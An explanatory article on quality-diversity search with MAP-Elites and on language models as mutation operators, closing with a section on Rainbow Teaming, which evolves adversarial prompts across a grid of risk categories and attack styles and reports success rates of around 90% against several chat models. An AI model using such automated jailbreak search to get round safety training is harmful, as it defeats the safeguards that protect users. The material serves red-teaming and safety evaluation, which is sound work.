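# Quality-diversity search with language models for finding adversarial prompts and scenarios

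## Quality-diversity search and the MAP-Elites archive

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that look for many good solutions of different kinds instead of one best solution. It comes from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. Much of the early work was in robotics, where a robot with a stock of different gaits can switch gaits after damage. Researchers now also use quality-diversity search to test AI systems. The system under test is the target, and a described situation in which it runs is a scenario. A single prompt is the simplest scenario. A solution is then a scenario that makes the target fail, and a language model produces new scenarios by rewriting old ones.

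A tester who wants to repair a target needs to know the different ways in which it fails, and ordinary optimization is poor at finding them. It scores each candidate, keeps the high scorers and varies them, so after enough rounds nearly all the survivors are variants of one early success. The same problem arises in falsification, the search for a run in which an autonomous system breaks a safety rule. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes earlier experiments on evolved soft robots in which variety came from separate runs, while each run got stuck on one peak and spent most of its time on similar designs. Restarting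 the search many times may help, but the runs can still all end in the same place.

### Fitness, descriptors and cells

The user of a quality-diversity method supplies two functions. The fitness f(x) is a number measuring how good a solution x is, which in failure search means how badly the target fails. The descriptor d(x) is a short list of features describing what kind of solution x is. In Mouret and Clune's running example, the solutions are robot designs, fitness is speed, and the descriptor could be height and weight. The descriptor only determines which other solutions x competes with and doesn't affect its fitness.

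The aim is to find the solution x with the largest f(x) among those with d(x) = z, for each descriptor value z. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) states the aim in this form for adversarial prompts. When descriptors are continuous, as height and weight are, z has infinitely many values and no search could treat each one separately. MAP-Elites, the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, therefore divides each continuous feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, the stored grid of cells is the archive, and the best solution found so far for a cell is its elite. The search then has a finite number of goals, such as finding the fastest tall and heavy robot and the fastest tall and light robot. Features such as topic or style are already divided into categories.

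The number of cells is the product of the number of intervals for each feature, so it grows quickly as features are added. Pugh, Soros and Stanley, in *Quality Diversity* (2016), described a maze-driving robot by the direction it mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gave five features with four values each, or 4⁵ = 1,024 cells.

Filling even a small grid can take a long search, because usually nobody knows in advance which solutions will land in which cell. For example, many robot blueprints give the same height and weight, and a blueprint has to be built or simulated before anyone can measure its energy use. Mouret and Clune remark that if it were possible to step directly from cell to cell, an exhaustive search of the grid would be enough and MAP-Elites would be unnecessary.

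### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search grew out of a more radical proposal to ignore fitness altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) start from the problem of deception, which arises when the solutions that score better along the way lead to a dead end. Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move, but it makes no progress. The way out is to push them together, which looks like a step backward, so a search that rewards only progress would discard it.

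Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from everything found so far. Its score is the average distance in behavior to the k nearest neighbors,

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor among the current population and a stored archive of earlier behaviors that were novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley tested it on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. Fitness was closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and behavior was simply the place where the robot stopped. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness-based search managed 3 of 40, slightly fewer than random selection, which managed 4.

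Removing two outer walls of the maze exposed a weakness in novelty search. The robot could now find endless new stopping places in the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for fitness. Another experiment grouped behaviors more coarsely by laying a grid over the maze and treating all stops within one square as the same behavior. The grid that slowed the search most, four squares by four, raised the number of evaluations from about 35,000 to about 117,000, but novelty search still solved the maze.

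Novelty alone is not enough for a tester, since scenarios can differ endlessly and all be harmless. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley reintroduced quality with novelty search with local competition, a variant that compares a solution's fitness only with that of its nearest neighbors in behavior. A slow kind of creature can then survive without outrunning a fast kind. MAP-Elites also uses local competition but simplifies it. A solution's nearest neighbors change as the archive fills up, whereas MAP-Elites uses cells with fixed boundaries and compares a new solution only with the one already in its cell.

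### The MAP-Elites loop

The default algorithm of Mouret and Clune runs as follows.

1. Seed the archive. Generate a number of random solutions, evaluate them and put each in its cell. Where several fall into one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Select a parent. Pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal probability, and take its elite.
3. Mutate. Make an altered copy x′ of the parent, or combine two parents. The procedure that does this is the mutation operator.
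4. Evaluate. Run x′ and record its fitness f(x′).
5. Assign x′ to a cell by computing d(x′). This may or may not be the parent's cell.
6. Replace if better. If the cell is empty, or if f(x′) is higher than the fitness of its elite, x′ takes the cell. Otherwise discard x′.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out.

MAP-Elites and a genetic algorithm with a single ranked population both select, mutate and evaluate solutions, but they differ in which existing solutions a new one competes with. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) isolates this difference by comparing MAP-Elites with a simple evolutionary algorithm, (μ+1), that keeps μ solutions, where μ equals the number of cells. Both algorithms choose parents at random and mutate them in the same way. In the (μ+1) algorithm, a new solution replaces the worst member of the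 whole population if it is better, whereas in MAP-Elites it competes only with the solution in its own cell.

Qian and colleagues prove that this one change can make a large difference. One of their problems is to choose at most k items, such as sensor positions, to maximize a total value with diminishing returns. They use the number of chosen items as the descriptor, so the archive holds a good set of every size, and MAP-Elites can build a good set of five by adding one well-chosen item to a good set of four. It therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in an expected time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. On some instances, the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential time to reach even nearly half of the best value. The theorem depends on a descriptor that suits the problem very well, so it shows that the advantage can be large but not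 how common it is.

Mouret and Clune's experiments gave more mixed results, and they call their data preliminary. In one task, they evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even on the single best solution. In another, they evolved soft robots on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly faster. Its elites also fell further short of the best known robot for their cells than the conventional algorithm's did, because that algorithm had concentrated on a few cells. A fixed amount of search spread over thousands of cells leaves little for each, and a tester who uses a very fine grid of failure types faces the same problem.

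### A market in nine cells

In an invented example, the target is a simulated market in which a hundred software agents, some buying and some selling, trade flour for one day. A scenario is a paragraph of text that sets up the day. A short one might read, "The morning price list reaches one buyer an hour late. Everyone else has it on time."

The descriptor has two features, which together define nine cells. The first is the type of disturbance: late information, a supply shock, or one dishonest agent. The second is how many agents the disturbance affects at first: one, a tenth of them, or half. For the dishonest agent, this counts the agents it misleads at the start. Fitness is the share of orders left unfilled at the close, from 0 to 1. On an undisturbed day, it is 0.04.

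The archive starts with two seed scenarios: the late price list described above, with a fitness of 0.05, and a midday supply shock that hits half the agents, with a fitness of 0.40. Four updates follow.

| Step | Parent | Cell of the new scenario | Fitness | Outcome | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | none | Late information, one agent | 0.05 | Enters an empty cell | 1 | 0.05 |
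| | none | Supply shock, half | 0.40 | Enters an empty cell | 2 | 0.45 |
| Update 1 | Late information, one agent | Late information, a tenth | 0.12 | Enters an empty cell | 3 | 0.57 |
| Update 2 | Supply shock, half | Supply shock, half | 0.55 | Replaces the elite at 0.40 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Update 3 | Late information, a tenth | Late information, a tenth | 0.09 | Loses to the elite at 0.12 | 3 | 0.72 |
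| Update 4 | Late information, a tenth | One dishonest agent, a tenth | 0.30 | Enters an empty cell | 4 | 1.02 |

In update 1, the late price list reaches ten agents instead of one. Update 2 moves the supply shock from midday to the opening, when traders have no stock in hand. Update 3 shortens the delay from an hour to ten minutes, which does less harm, so the algorithm discards the scenario. Update 4 replaces the delay with a false copy of the price list, which one agent passes to ten others.

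The last two columns lead to the usual measures of an archive, coverage and QD-score. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here 4/9 or about 44%. The QD-score is the sum of the fitness values of all elites, with empty cells counting as zero, which here gives 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.30 = 1.02. It rises when a search fills a new cell or improves an old one. The mean fitness of the elites is a worse measure because it can fall when a search fills a new cell, as in update 1, which lowers it from 0.225 to 0.19 without removing any scenario. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) prefers the QD-score for this reason, since average-based measures penalize a search for finding weak solutions of a new kind.

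QD-scores are comparable only between archives with the same grid and the same fitness scale. For example, splitting each cell in two can nearly double the score even if the search finds no new kinds of failure. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) proposes a score that measures how well good solutions cover the space of behaviors without dividing it into cells.

### Why a weak elite is worth keeping

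The late price list that reached ten agents was barely a failure, with a fitness of 0.12, but it was the parent of the dishonest-agent scenario, which had a fitness of 0.30. If a single ranked population with room for two solutions had gone through the same steps, update 1 would have pushed out the seed at 0.05 and update 2 the scenario at 0.12. Both survivors would have been supply shocks that hit half the agents, and update 4 would have had no parent.

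A stepping stone is an archived solution that becomes the starting point for success in another cell. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which describes a system that generates training environments for simulated walkers, observes that stepping stones need not increasingly resemble the final solution and that nobody knows them in advance. The archive therefore keeps the best solution in every cell.

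There is some direct evidence that archives work this way. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in their neural-network task, they found that most parents came from the same region of the grid as their offspring, but that over many generations the lineages of four randomly chosen elites passed through distant regions. In a related experiment they cite, MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a similar advantage with adversarial prompts, where versions of their search that ignored the archive or mutated only within a cell did worse.

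Drawing parents mainly from the strongest elites can harm a quality-diversity search. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini et al., 2026), which presents failure discovery as a search for distinct failures, tested this on a simulated walking robot. Its algorithm, Dominated Novelty Search, uses an archive of limited size with no grid. A moderate preference for fit parents did no better than choosing parents at random. A strong preference cut the QD-score by 44% in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64% in one of 4,096. Coverage, computed by projecting the archive onto a grid, fell from 0.9999 to 0.517, while the maximum fitness hardly changed, so a tester who tracked only the worst failure found so far would have missed the decline. Although the test used a robot rather than a language model, the mechanism, too many offspring from too few parents, does not depend on what the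 solutions are.

MAP-Elites can also reach dead ends. A weak solution doesn't compete with stronger ones in other cells, but each cell keeps only its fittest solution, and the one it replaces may have been a better starting point. Pugh and co-authors tried a variant that saves a second, weaker solution in each cell with a probability of 30%. In their two larger mazes, with the robot's final position as the descriptor, this variant got significantly further than standard MAP-Elites.

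### Why a full grid is not evidence of danger

An empty cell accepts the first solution that falls into it, however weak. Coverage therefore measures how many kinds of scenario the search has produced, and a search can fill every cell without finding a serious failure. In the small maze of *Quality Diversity*, a perfect archive would have scored 1,024,000, or 1,000 points in each of 1,024 cells. Most MAP-Elites runs came close, scoring between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many of their cells held robots that had only driven around inside the main trap.

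The QD-score removes only part of the ambiguity. If all nine cells of the market archive held scenarios with a fitness of 0.05, barely above the 0.04 of an ordinary day, coverage would be 100% and the QD-score would be 0.45. The two seeds have the same QD-score, but one of them left 40% of orders unfilled. To judge how severe the failures are, one has to compare each elite's fitness with how the target performs under normal conditions.

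A high fitness in a cell doesn't show how often the failure would occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Finding the most likely failure requires a probabilistic model of the disturbances. Estimating the probability of rare failures usually involves importance sampling, which generates scenarios and converts their results into a probability. MAP-Elites looks for the worst case in each cell without a probabilistic model, so its archive may contain a supply shock that hits half the market at the opening bell without indicating whether that would happen once a year or never.

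Comparisons between targets need even more care. Testers of language models often report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts judged to have made the target fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often do not support conclusions about which system is safer, because they compare unlike things or rest on measurements of low validity. The same objection applies to an archive, because its prompts are the best that a search found against one particular target. The share that succeeds therefore depends on the length of the search and the choice of cells as well as on the target.

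An empty cell does not prove safety. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty either because no solution has that descriptor or because the search has failed to find one that exists. The market example illustrates the second reason. Four updates have not produced late information that first affects half the agents, though this disturbance is easy to imagine and might be the worst of all.

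## How language models mutate and recombine scenarios

The market example turned one late buyer into ten and a delay into a false price list, without explaining how these changes were produced. In a real search, the mutation operator has to produce thousands of them. Making a new scenario from one parent scenario is mutation in the narrow sense, while making one from several parents is recombination, or crossover.

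Most offspring must be valid, which for a scenario means that the target can run in it. They must also resemble their parents, because otherwise they lose whatever made the parents harmful and the search does no better than writing scenarios from scratch. But some offspring must behave differently from their parents, or the search would never fill a new cell.

### Why random edits fail

Evolutionary computation traditionally makes random changes. This works for neural network weights, where a small enough change alters the network's behavior only slightly. But Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolution through Large Models* that replacing a single symbol in program code can change everything the program does. English prose has a similar problem. Swapping random letters in the late price list scenario produces a typing error, and swapping random words might produce "The morning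 price list reaches one flour an hour late." Turning the late list into a false one requires changing several words together, and a random operator would have to make all those changes at once.

Lehman and colleagues tested how often a single mutation could repair a short function containing up to five bugs. The function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and the bugs were four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. The conventional operator, which changes random nodes in the program's syntax tree, succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs grew, and never in 100,000 trials with all five. A language model could still repair all five, and its success rate dropped noticeably only with the wrong divisor, which was a different kind of bug from the others.

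The comparison favored the language model because it received the message "Fixed bugs" and could read a comment explaining what the function should do, and a random operator can't use either. The result still shows that a language model can make several matching changes in one step.

Random edits work better on tasks where nonsensical text does little harm. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts for an image generator, which works even when prompts are ungrammatical. Cutting two prompts at a random point and joining the pieces was a strong baseline, although a language model still did substantially better.

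### Evolution through Large Models

The language model in the 2022 experiments was a diff model with 300 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. A diff model is trained on records of code changes, each containing a file, the change, and the commit message in which the programmer described it. The model learns to predict the change from the file and the message, so during a search the message works as an instruction. Lehman and colleagues used three messages, which described a change to the main function (chosen 40% of the time), a change to its parameters (30%) and a small change (30%).

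They combined this operator with MAP-Elites to design simulated two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs. Each solution was a Python program that builds a robot, and its fitness was the distance the robot traveled on flat ground. The descriptor was the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into twelve intervals, which gave 1,728 cells. Each run started from one of four hand-written programs and evaluated 1,024,000 mutations, with three runs per starting program.

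Runs from most of the starting programs filled nearly the whole grid, although the diff model had never seen a program of this kind. Runs that started from a program for a simple square spread across the grid more slowly, because building heavy robots required joining many squares with loops or nested function calls, and some runs took a long time to produce programs that did this. The diff model made more useful changes when the programs built robots through an ordinary Python class than when they listed the parts directly, presumably because the class looked more like its training data.

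The changes that MAP-Elites accepted then became training data for the diff model. After this training, a significantly larger share of the model's changes produced programs that ran, and the searches filled more cells and reached much higher QD-scores. Preliminary tests of further rounds showed diminishing returns.

Lehman and colleagues also used the archives to train new models. They collected every program from nine runs that had entered an archive and reached at least half of the best fitness known for its cell. This gave 280,000 examples, and a stricter threshold of 80% gave 95,000. Language models trained on these programs wrote robots about as good and as varied as a sample of the same size from the data. Models trained on just the 13,000 final elites generally did worse, so it is worth saving the solutions that a search later replaces.

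In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained the models to design a robot for a given terrain, such as a tunnel or bumpy ground. The models tended to produce a single design for each terrain that worked on that terrain but failed on the others. Training was fragile and sometimes diverged.

Robots descended from a circular starting design earned high QD-scores, but many moved chaotically in ways that seemed to depend on the flat test ground, and the researchers left them out of the training data. A search for failures could likewise fill its archive with scenarios that depend on a quirk of the simulator. The robot experiments also don't show how much of the success came from the language model, because the researchers compared it directly with random mutation only on two small bug-fixing tasks.

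To use a diff model on the market example, a tester could write each scenario as a short settings file, with one line for the length of the delay and one for the number of buyers affected. Given the message "Small change to the delay", the model might change 60 minutes to 45. Given "Changed who gets the list late", it might replace the buyer with a group of sellers and add a line that defines the group.

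### Parents as examples

In language model crossover, Meyerson and colleagues write several parents one below the other, let the model continue the list, and treat each new item as an offspring. The method needs no record of changes and no instruction, because a model trained to predict the next word tends to continue a list in the pattern of its first items.

They first used strings of six binary digits to check whether offspring were valid and resembled their parents. As the number of parents in the list rose, the share of valid offspring approached 100%. The model produced the most new strings with four parents, and with five it more often copied one of them. In a separate test, parents close to a string of all ones produced offspring closer to all ones than to all zeros, and the reverse held for parents close to all zeros.

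The method had no clear advantage on a task that random edits handle well. It evolved a string of ten ones in 16 of 20 runs, while conventional crossover with random bit flips succeeded in all 20. The method's strength is that the same procedure also works on sentences, equations and code. In a smaller version of the walking-robot search, listing more parents, up to three, generally filled more cells and raised QD-scores. Even with the largest model tested, only about 30% of the offspring were valid robots.

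Meyerson and colleagues explain the method by comparing it to algorithms that fit a probability distribution to good solutions and then sample from it. Given parents x₁, …, xₖ, an ideal algorithm of this type would sample from

D* = argmax p(D) · Π p(xᵢ | D),

where D ranges over the kinds of list that might occur in the model's training data and p(D) is how probable each kind is beforehand. The product rewards distributions that make the parents likely. With few parents the prior p(D) has more influence, so the offspring lean toward what is common in the training data. On binary strings, the model's predictions did move closer to those of a simple algorithm of this type as the number of parents increased.

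The order of the parents also affects the offspring. When Meyerson and colleagues sorted parent binary strings from few ones to many, the offspring tended to have more ones than with the reverse order. A tester could similarly sort scenarios from mild to severe to try to get more severe offspring.

In the market example, the list might contain the price list that reaches one buyer late, the one that reaches ten agents late, and the supply shock that hits half the market at the opening. A plausible next item is "Half of the agents start the day with yesterday's price list." This takes the type of disturbance from the first two parents and the scale from the third. It would fill the cell for late information affecting half the agents, which was still empty after four updates.

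### Telling the model what to change

In instructed mutation, the prompt specifies what kind of change the model should make. The commit messages used in 2022 were an early form of such instructions. By 2023, instructed mutation was the most common way to use a language model in evolutionary search, judging by a survey table in *Language Model Crossover*. It became easier with instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests in ordinary language. Even in 2022, general models that edited code on request outperformed the specialized diff model on the bug-fixing task.

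*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) aims to generate useful mathematics practice questions for a model. The mutator must choose one of five operations: generalize the setting, combine interacting conditions, invert the task, ask for a different quantity, or exchange a concept for its mathematical dual. The prompt discourages merely substituting new numbers. Limiting the choice of operations helps prevent trivial edits, which would satisfy a request that allowed any change.

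The acceptance rule in that method differs from the one in MAP-Elites. If a mutation changes the score of the current batch of questions from r to r′, the algorithm accepts it with probability

min{1, exp((r′ − r)/β)}, with β = 0.1.

It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a drop of 0.1 about 37% of the time, whereas MAP-Elites never accepts a drop within a cell. The same mutator can work with either rule, because proposing a change and deciding whether to keep it are separate steps.

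For the market, the instruction could be "Keep the type of disturbance, but let it affect half the agents at first." Applied to the late price list, it might yield "The morning price list reaches fifty of the hundred agents an hour late." Crossover might reach this cell by chance, but here the tester requests it directly. With text, unlike with robot blueprints, the tester can often name the target cell in the instruction, and Rainbow Teaming's mutation relies on this.

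### How far a mutation moves

An instruction can also state how large the change should be, but models do not always comply. *LLaMEA* (2024), a system that evolves optimization algorithms, let the model choose whether to refine or redesign the parent algorithm. GPT-4 sometimes adjusted numerical settings and sometimes introduced new logic. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (Yin, Kononova and colleagues, 2024) built on this system and asked for changes to 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the code. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes regardless of the percentage requested. GPT-4o came much closer to the requested amount, especially when the prompt converted the percentage into a number of lines. Newer models may count lines better.

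Even perfect control over the amount of text would not control the effect. Changing "one" to "fifty" in the price-list scenario alters one word and possibly the whole trading day, while a complete paraphrase may alter nothing. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, therefore trained a mutator on measured changes in behavior. Their solutions are trading policies written in English, which the same language model translates into programs. They run parent and child on the same historical prices and define the size of the mutation as

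d(a, b) = (1/N) · Σ 1[a(sₜ) ≠ b(sₜ)],

the share of N market states sₜ in which policies a and b give different trading signals. A value of 0 means that the two behave identically on these data.

To obtain training examples, they took successful programs, damaged them step by step with random but grammatical edits, and reversed the sequences so that each example led from a worse program to a better one. They measured the distance between the two programs and labeled it low (below 0.165), medium, or high (above 0.466), leaving out examples near the boundaries. A second language model described the programs in English. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 13,551 of these mutations to make changes of a requested size. Finally, they trained it on pairs of children of the same parent to prefer the child whose distance from the parent better matched the request.

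Siper and colleagues tested seven mutation systems in 36 searches each. The average correlation between the requested and actual size of an edit was 0.824 for the fully trained mutator, 0.310 without the training on pairs, and 0.018 for a version that saw the words "low", "medium" and "high" but had not learned from measured distances. Changes to numerical parameters made up 86.4% of the fully trained mutator's low-strength edits but only 0.46% of its high-strength edits, which mostly replaced indicators, comparisons or larger parts of the policy.

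Better control made the search faster. The training on pairs raised the area under the curve of the best validation score found so far, which measures how early a search makes progress, from 528 to 751. But it did not raise average fitness on later price data that the search had not used (0.448 against 0.481). A matched model that edited code instead of English reached an area of 693, so the advantage of English was modest. Conventional edits to the syntax tree reached 570 and severely reduced fitness in 14% of cases, compared with 9% for mutations in English.

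A tester could make the same measurement in the market example by running parent and child on the same day and calculating the share of orders that end differently. Trading programs are deterministic, but agents built on language models may act differently in two runs of the same scenario, so the tester would first have to measure that variation.

It is less clear how large a mutation should be. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models as mutation operators on eight tasks, including route planning and prompt writing. Models whose offspring differed more from their parents tended to finish with worse solutions. This association disappeared once the analysis included how often offspring improved on their parents, which suggests that large mutations do harm mainly because they seldom lead to improvements. When the researchers took a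 model that was good at refining solutions and replaced some of its offspring with those of a poor refiner, results worsened sharply on two of three tasks and less consistently on the third.

These searches kept one ranked population and counted only the best solution, so a large step that produced something weak but new had no value. In MAP-Elites, the same step might fill an empty cell. The study is therefore good evidence for using small steps to improve an elite, but not for using them to find a new kind of failure.

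### Texts the mutator rarely writes

*Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) describes a traditional mutation operator as equally likely to produce any solution one random edit away. A language model is much more likely to make some changes than others, which is why its offspring make sense, but this can also narrow the search. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025) reports that a language model's mutations tended to reduce the population's diversity, so the researchers applied them to fewer individuals.

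Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied mutation by a language model without selection. They had the model mutate a small program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid change. To separate structure from detail, they reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its loops and conditions but not its actions or directions. They ran 150 such chains, covering 50 wordings of the instruction. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, while random replacement of program parts produced about 143. Many chains ended in a short cycle, such as two programs that alternated indefinitely.

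The wording of the instruction made a large difference, and even similar-sounding instructions could give very different results. An instruction to include "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, while one that asked for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Results also varied widely between models. Among the seven tested, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. The model comparison used only one chain for each model and instruction, and all the experiments used one small programming language, so the exact numbers may not carry over to scenarios in English.

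These findings support a general objection to using a language model as the mutation operator. The archive can keep only what the model writes. If the model produces a certain text from a given parent with probability q, the search needs on average 1/q attempts from that parent to obtain it. An empty cell does not itself make the model more likely to write a text that fits it, and naming the cell in the instruction helps only if it raises q. The search may therefore miss failures that require unusual wording or an unfamiliar situation, even if the grid has a cell for them.

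The search can build a scenario over many attempts instead of writing it in one. Suppose a scenario differs from a seed by ten changes that must be made in a fixed order, and the mutator makes the right next change with probability 1/20. The chance of making all ten independently in one sample is (1/20)¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the archive keeps each intermediate version, the search needs an average of 20 attempts per change, or 200 in total. If nine cells are filled and the search therefore picks the right parent only one time in nine, the expected total is still only 1,800.

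Two experiments by Meyerson and colleagues show the benefit of building on earlier results. In the first, MAP-Elites rewrote three gloomy quotations to be more positive, using distance from the original as the descriptor. After 2,500 offspring, it had a higher QD-score for every quotation than a control that generated the same number of offspring from the three originals alone. The second experiment searched for prompts that would produce an image dominated by one color. Prompts requested directly from the language model soon stopped improving, while those found by evolutionary search continued to improve.

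The argument from small steps requires that each intermediate text enter the archive and that each step be reasonably likely. The loops that Gurkan and colleagues found cast doubt on the second condition, since a mutator that keeps returning to familiar forms may undo an unusual feature as soon as it appears. An archive offers some protection. In their chains, each program replaced its parent, whereas MAP-Elites keeps an unusual elite available until something fitter takes its cell. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection can push a model out of its familiar forms.

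A tester can also change the mutator. Meyerson and colleagues prove that, in principle, for any mutation operator there is a setting of a language model's weights that imitates it as closely as desired. The proof gives no method for finding that setting, but it implies that the narrowness comes from the particular model and prompt, not from language models in general. Training the model further on accepted changes altered the operator in *Evolution through Large Models*, and changing the instruction or using a reasoning model altered it in the chains without selection. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running such chains before a search to find an instruction that keeps producing new forms.

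## Rainbow Teaming and its variants

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts MAP-Elites to red teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it. The default MAP-Elites loop produces a new solution and then assigns it to a cell. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first, and the mutator then writes a prompt to fit it. Several later methods for finding adversarial prompts are modifications of Rainbow Teaming.

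### The algorithm

The user supplies a mutator, a judge, and the features that define the archive. The judge is a model or rule that decides which of two failures is worse. Each filled cell of the archive holds the elite prompt, the target's response to it, and a fitness value. Once the archive has seed prompts, each iteration runs as follows.

1. Pick a parent. Draw a prompt x from the archive, with the same probability for every prompt.
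2. Pick a destination. Draw a cell z′ other than the parent's, with a preference for cells of low fitness.
3. Mutate once per feature. If the archive has K features, the mutator rewrites the prompt K times in a row, each time to match one feature of z′. The result is x′.
4. Drop near-copies. Compare x′ with x using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences, and discard x′ if the score reaches 0.6.
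5. Run the target on x′ and record the response.
6. Update the cell. If z′ is empty, x′ takes it. Otherwise the judge compares the target's response to x′ with its response to the current elite, and x′ takes the cell if its response is the worse of the two.

The label z′ is a prescribed descriptor, meaning that the search chooses it before the text is written and gives it to the mutator as an instruction. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this to classifying finished prompts because a classifier can make mistakes. Prescribed labels also make the mutator write for categories it would otherwise rarely cover, and let the search avoid cells that already hold effective prompts. But the loop stores x′ under z′ without checking that x′ fits the label.

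Fitness matters less here than in MAP-Elites because it affects only the choice of destination in step 2, while replacement depends on the judge. In the safety experiments, fitness is the probability that a response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

### A missing minus sign

The pseudocode gives the probability of choosing cell z as

p(z) ∝ exp(F[z]/t),

where F[z] is the fitness of the cell's elite and t is a temperature, set to 0.1. As printed, this formula favors cells with high fitness. The comment next to it and the main text both say that the search favors low fitness, so the exponent has almost certainly lost a minus sign. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a variant of the method, print the rule as

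p(z) = exp((1 − F[z])/t) / Σ exp((1 − F[w])/t),

where the sum runs over all cells w. This version does favor low fitness. The factor exp(1/t) cancels, so it is the same as making p(z) proportional to exp(−F[z]/t).

At a temperature of 0.1, a cell with fitness 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be the destination as one with fitness 0.9, since exp(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1,097. If 99 of 100 cells have reached a fitness of 1 and the last is still at 0, the last cell receives about 99.6% of the draws. That is efficient if the cell is merely difficult, but if the target has no such failure, the search uses nearly all its remaining budget looking for one. With the sign as printed, the last cell would receive about one draw in two million, and the search would keep working on cells it had already solved. Anyone who reimplements the method from the pseudocode needs to correct this line.

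### One iteration with trivia questions

One harmless application in the 2024 paper is a search for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The target is Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model from Meta, and the larger, stronger Llama 2-chat 70B is the oracle that supplies the reference answers. The archive has three features: topic (ten categories), question word (where, who, what or when) and length (ten intervals between 24 and 96 characters). These categories make 400 cells, although the paper's settings list an archive size of 100.

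Suppose the search draws the parent "Who wrote the novel Moby-Dick?" from the arts and entertainment topic. Its destination is a cell with no successes so far, defined by the topic nature and environment, the question word "what", and a length of roughly 75 to 81 characters. The mutator then makes three rewrites.

The mutator changes the topic first, which might give "Who first described the sperm whale?" Changing the question word then gives "What is the main food of the sperm whale?" To change the length, the mutator is told only to lengthen or shorten the question. It might produce "What is the main food of the sperm whale, the largest of the toothed whales?", which has 76 characters. The new question shares almost no word sequences with the parent, so it passes the similarity filter.

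Both models now answer in one or two words. If the target answers "krill" and the oracle answers "squid", the judge checks whether the question is factual and objective and whether the oracle's answer is better. Both conditions hold here, so the question enters the cell with a fitness of 1. If the target had also answered "squid", the search would have added the question to an empty cell as a stepping stone, with a fitness of 0.1, but discarded it if the cell was occupied.

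Samvelyan and colleagues started this search from 256 questions in a public trivia dataset and ran it for 1,000 iterations. The search filled 97% of the cells, with a mean fitness of 0.91. A stored question can only have a fitness of 0.1 or 1, so roughly nine in ten stored questions must have been successes.

Success here means that the judge preferred the oracle's answer, which does not always mean the target's answer was wrong. In one published example, the target names the ship in *Moby-Dick* as the USS Enterprise and the oracle correctly names the Pequod. Another example asks where a famous equation for gravity was first proposed. The target answers "Galileo" and the oracle answers "Cambridge". The target does not name a place, but it is doubtful that the question has one correct answer. The design also needs an oracle that is clearly better than the target, so it does not work when the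 target is the strongest model available.

### Attack results in 2024

The main experiments were searches for prompts that draw unsafe responses. The archive was a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play. An instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B acted as both mutator and judge. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations and produced one prompt for each of the 100 cells.

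GPT-4, which was not used in the search, classified the target's responses. It classified about 92% of the final prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models with weaker safety training. Larger targets were no safer, as at least 90% of the prompts also succeeded against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat.

These rates are for models run without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. An older Llama 2 system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate against the 7B model from 92% to 51%. Meta had withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

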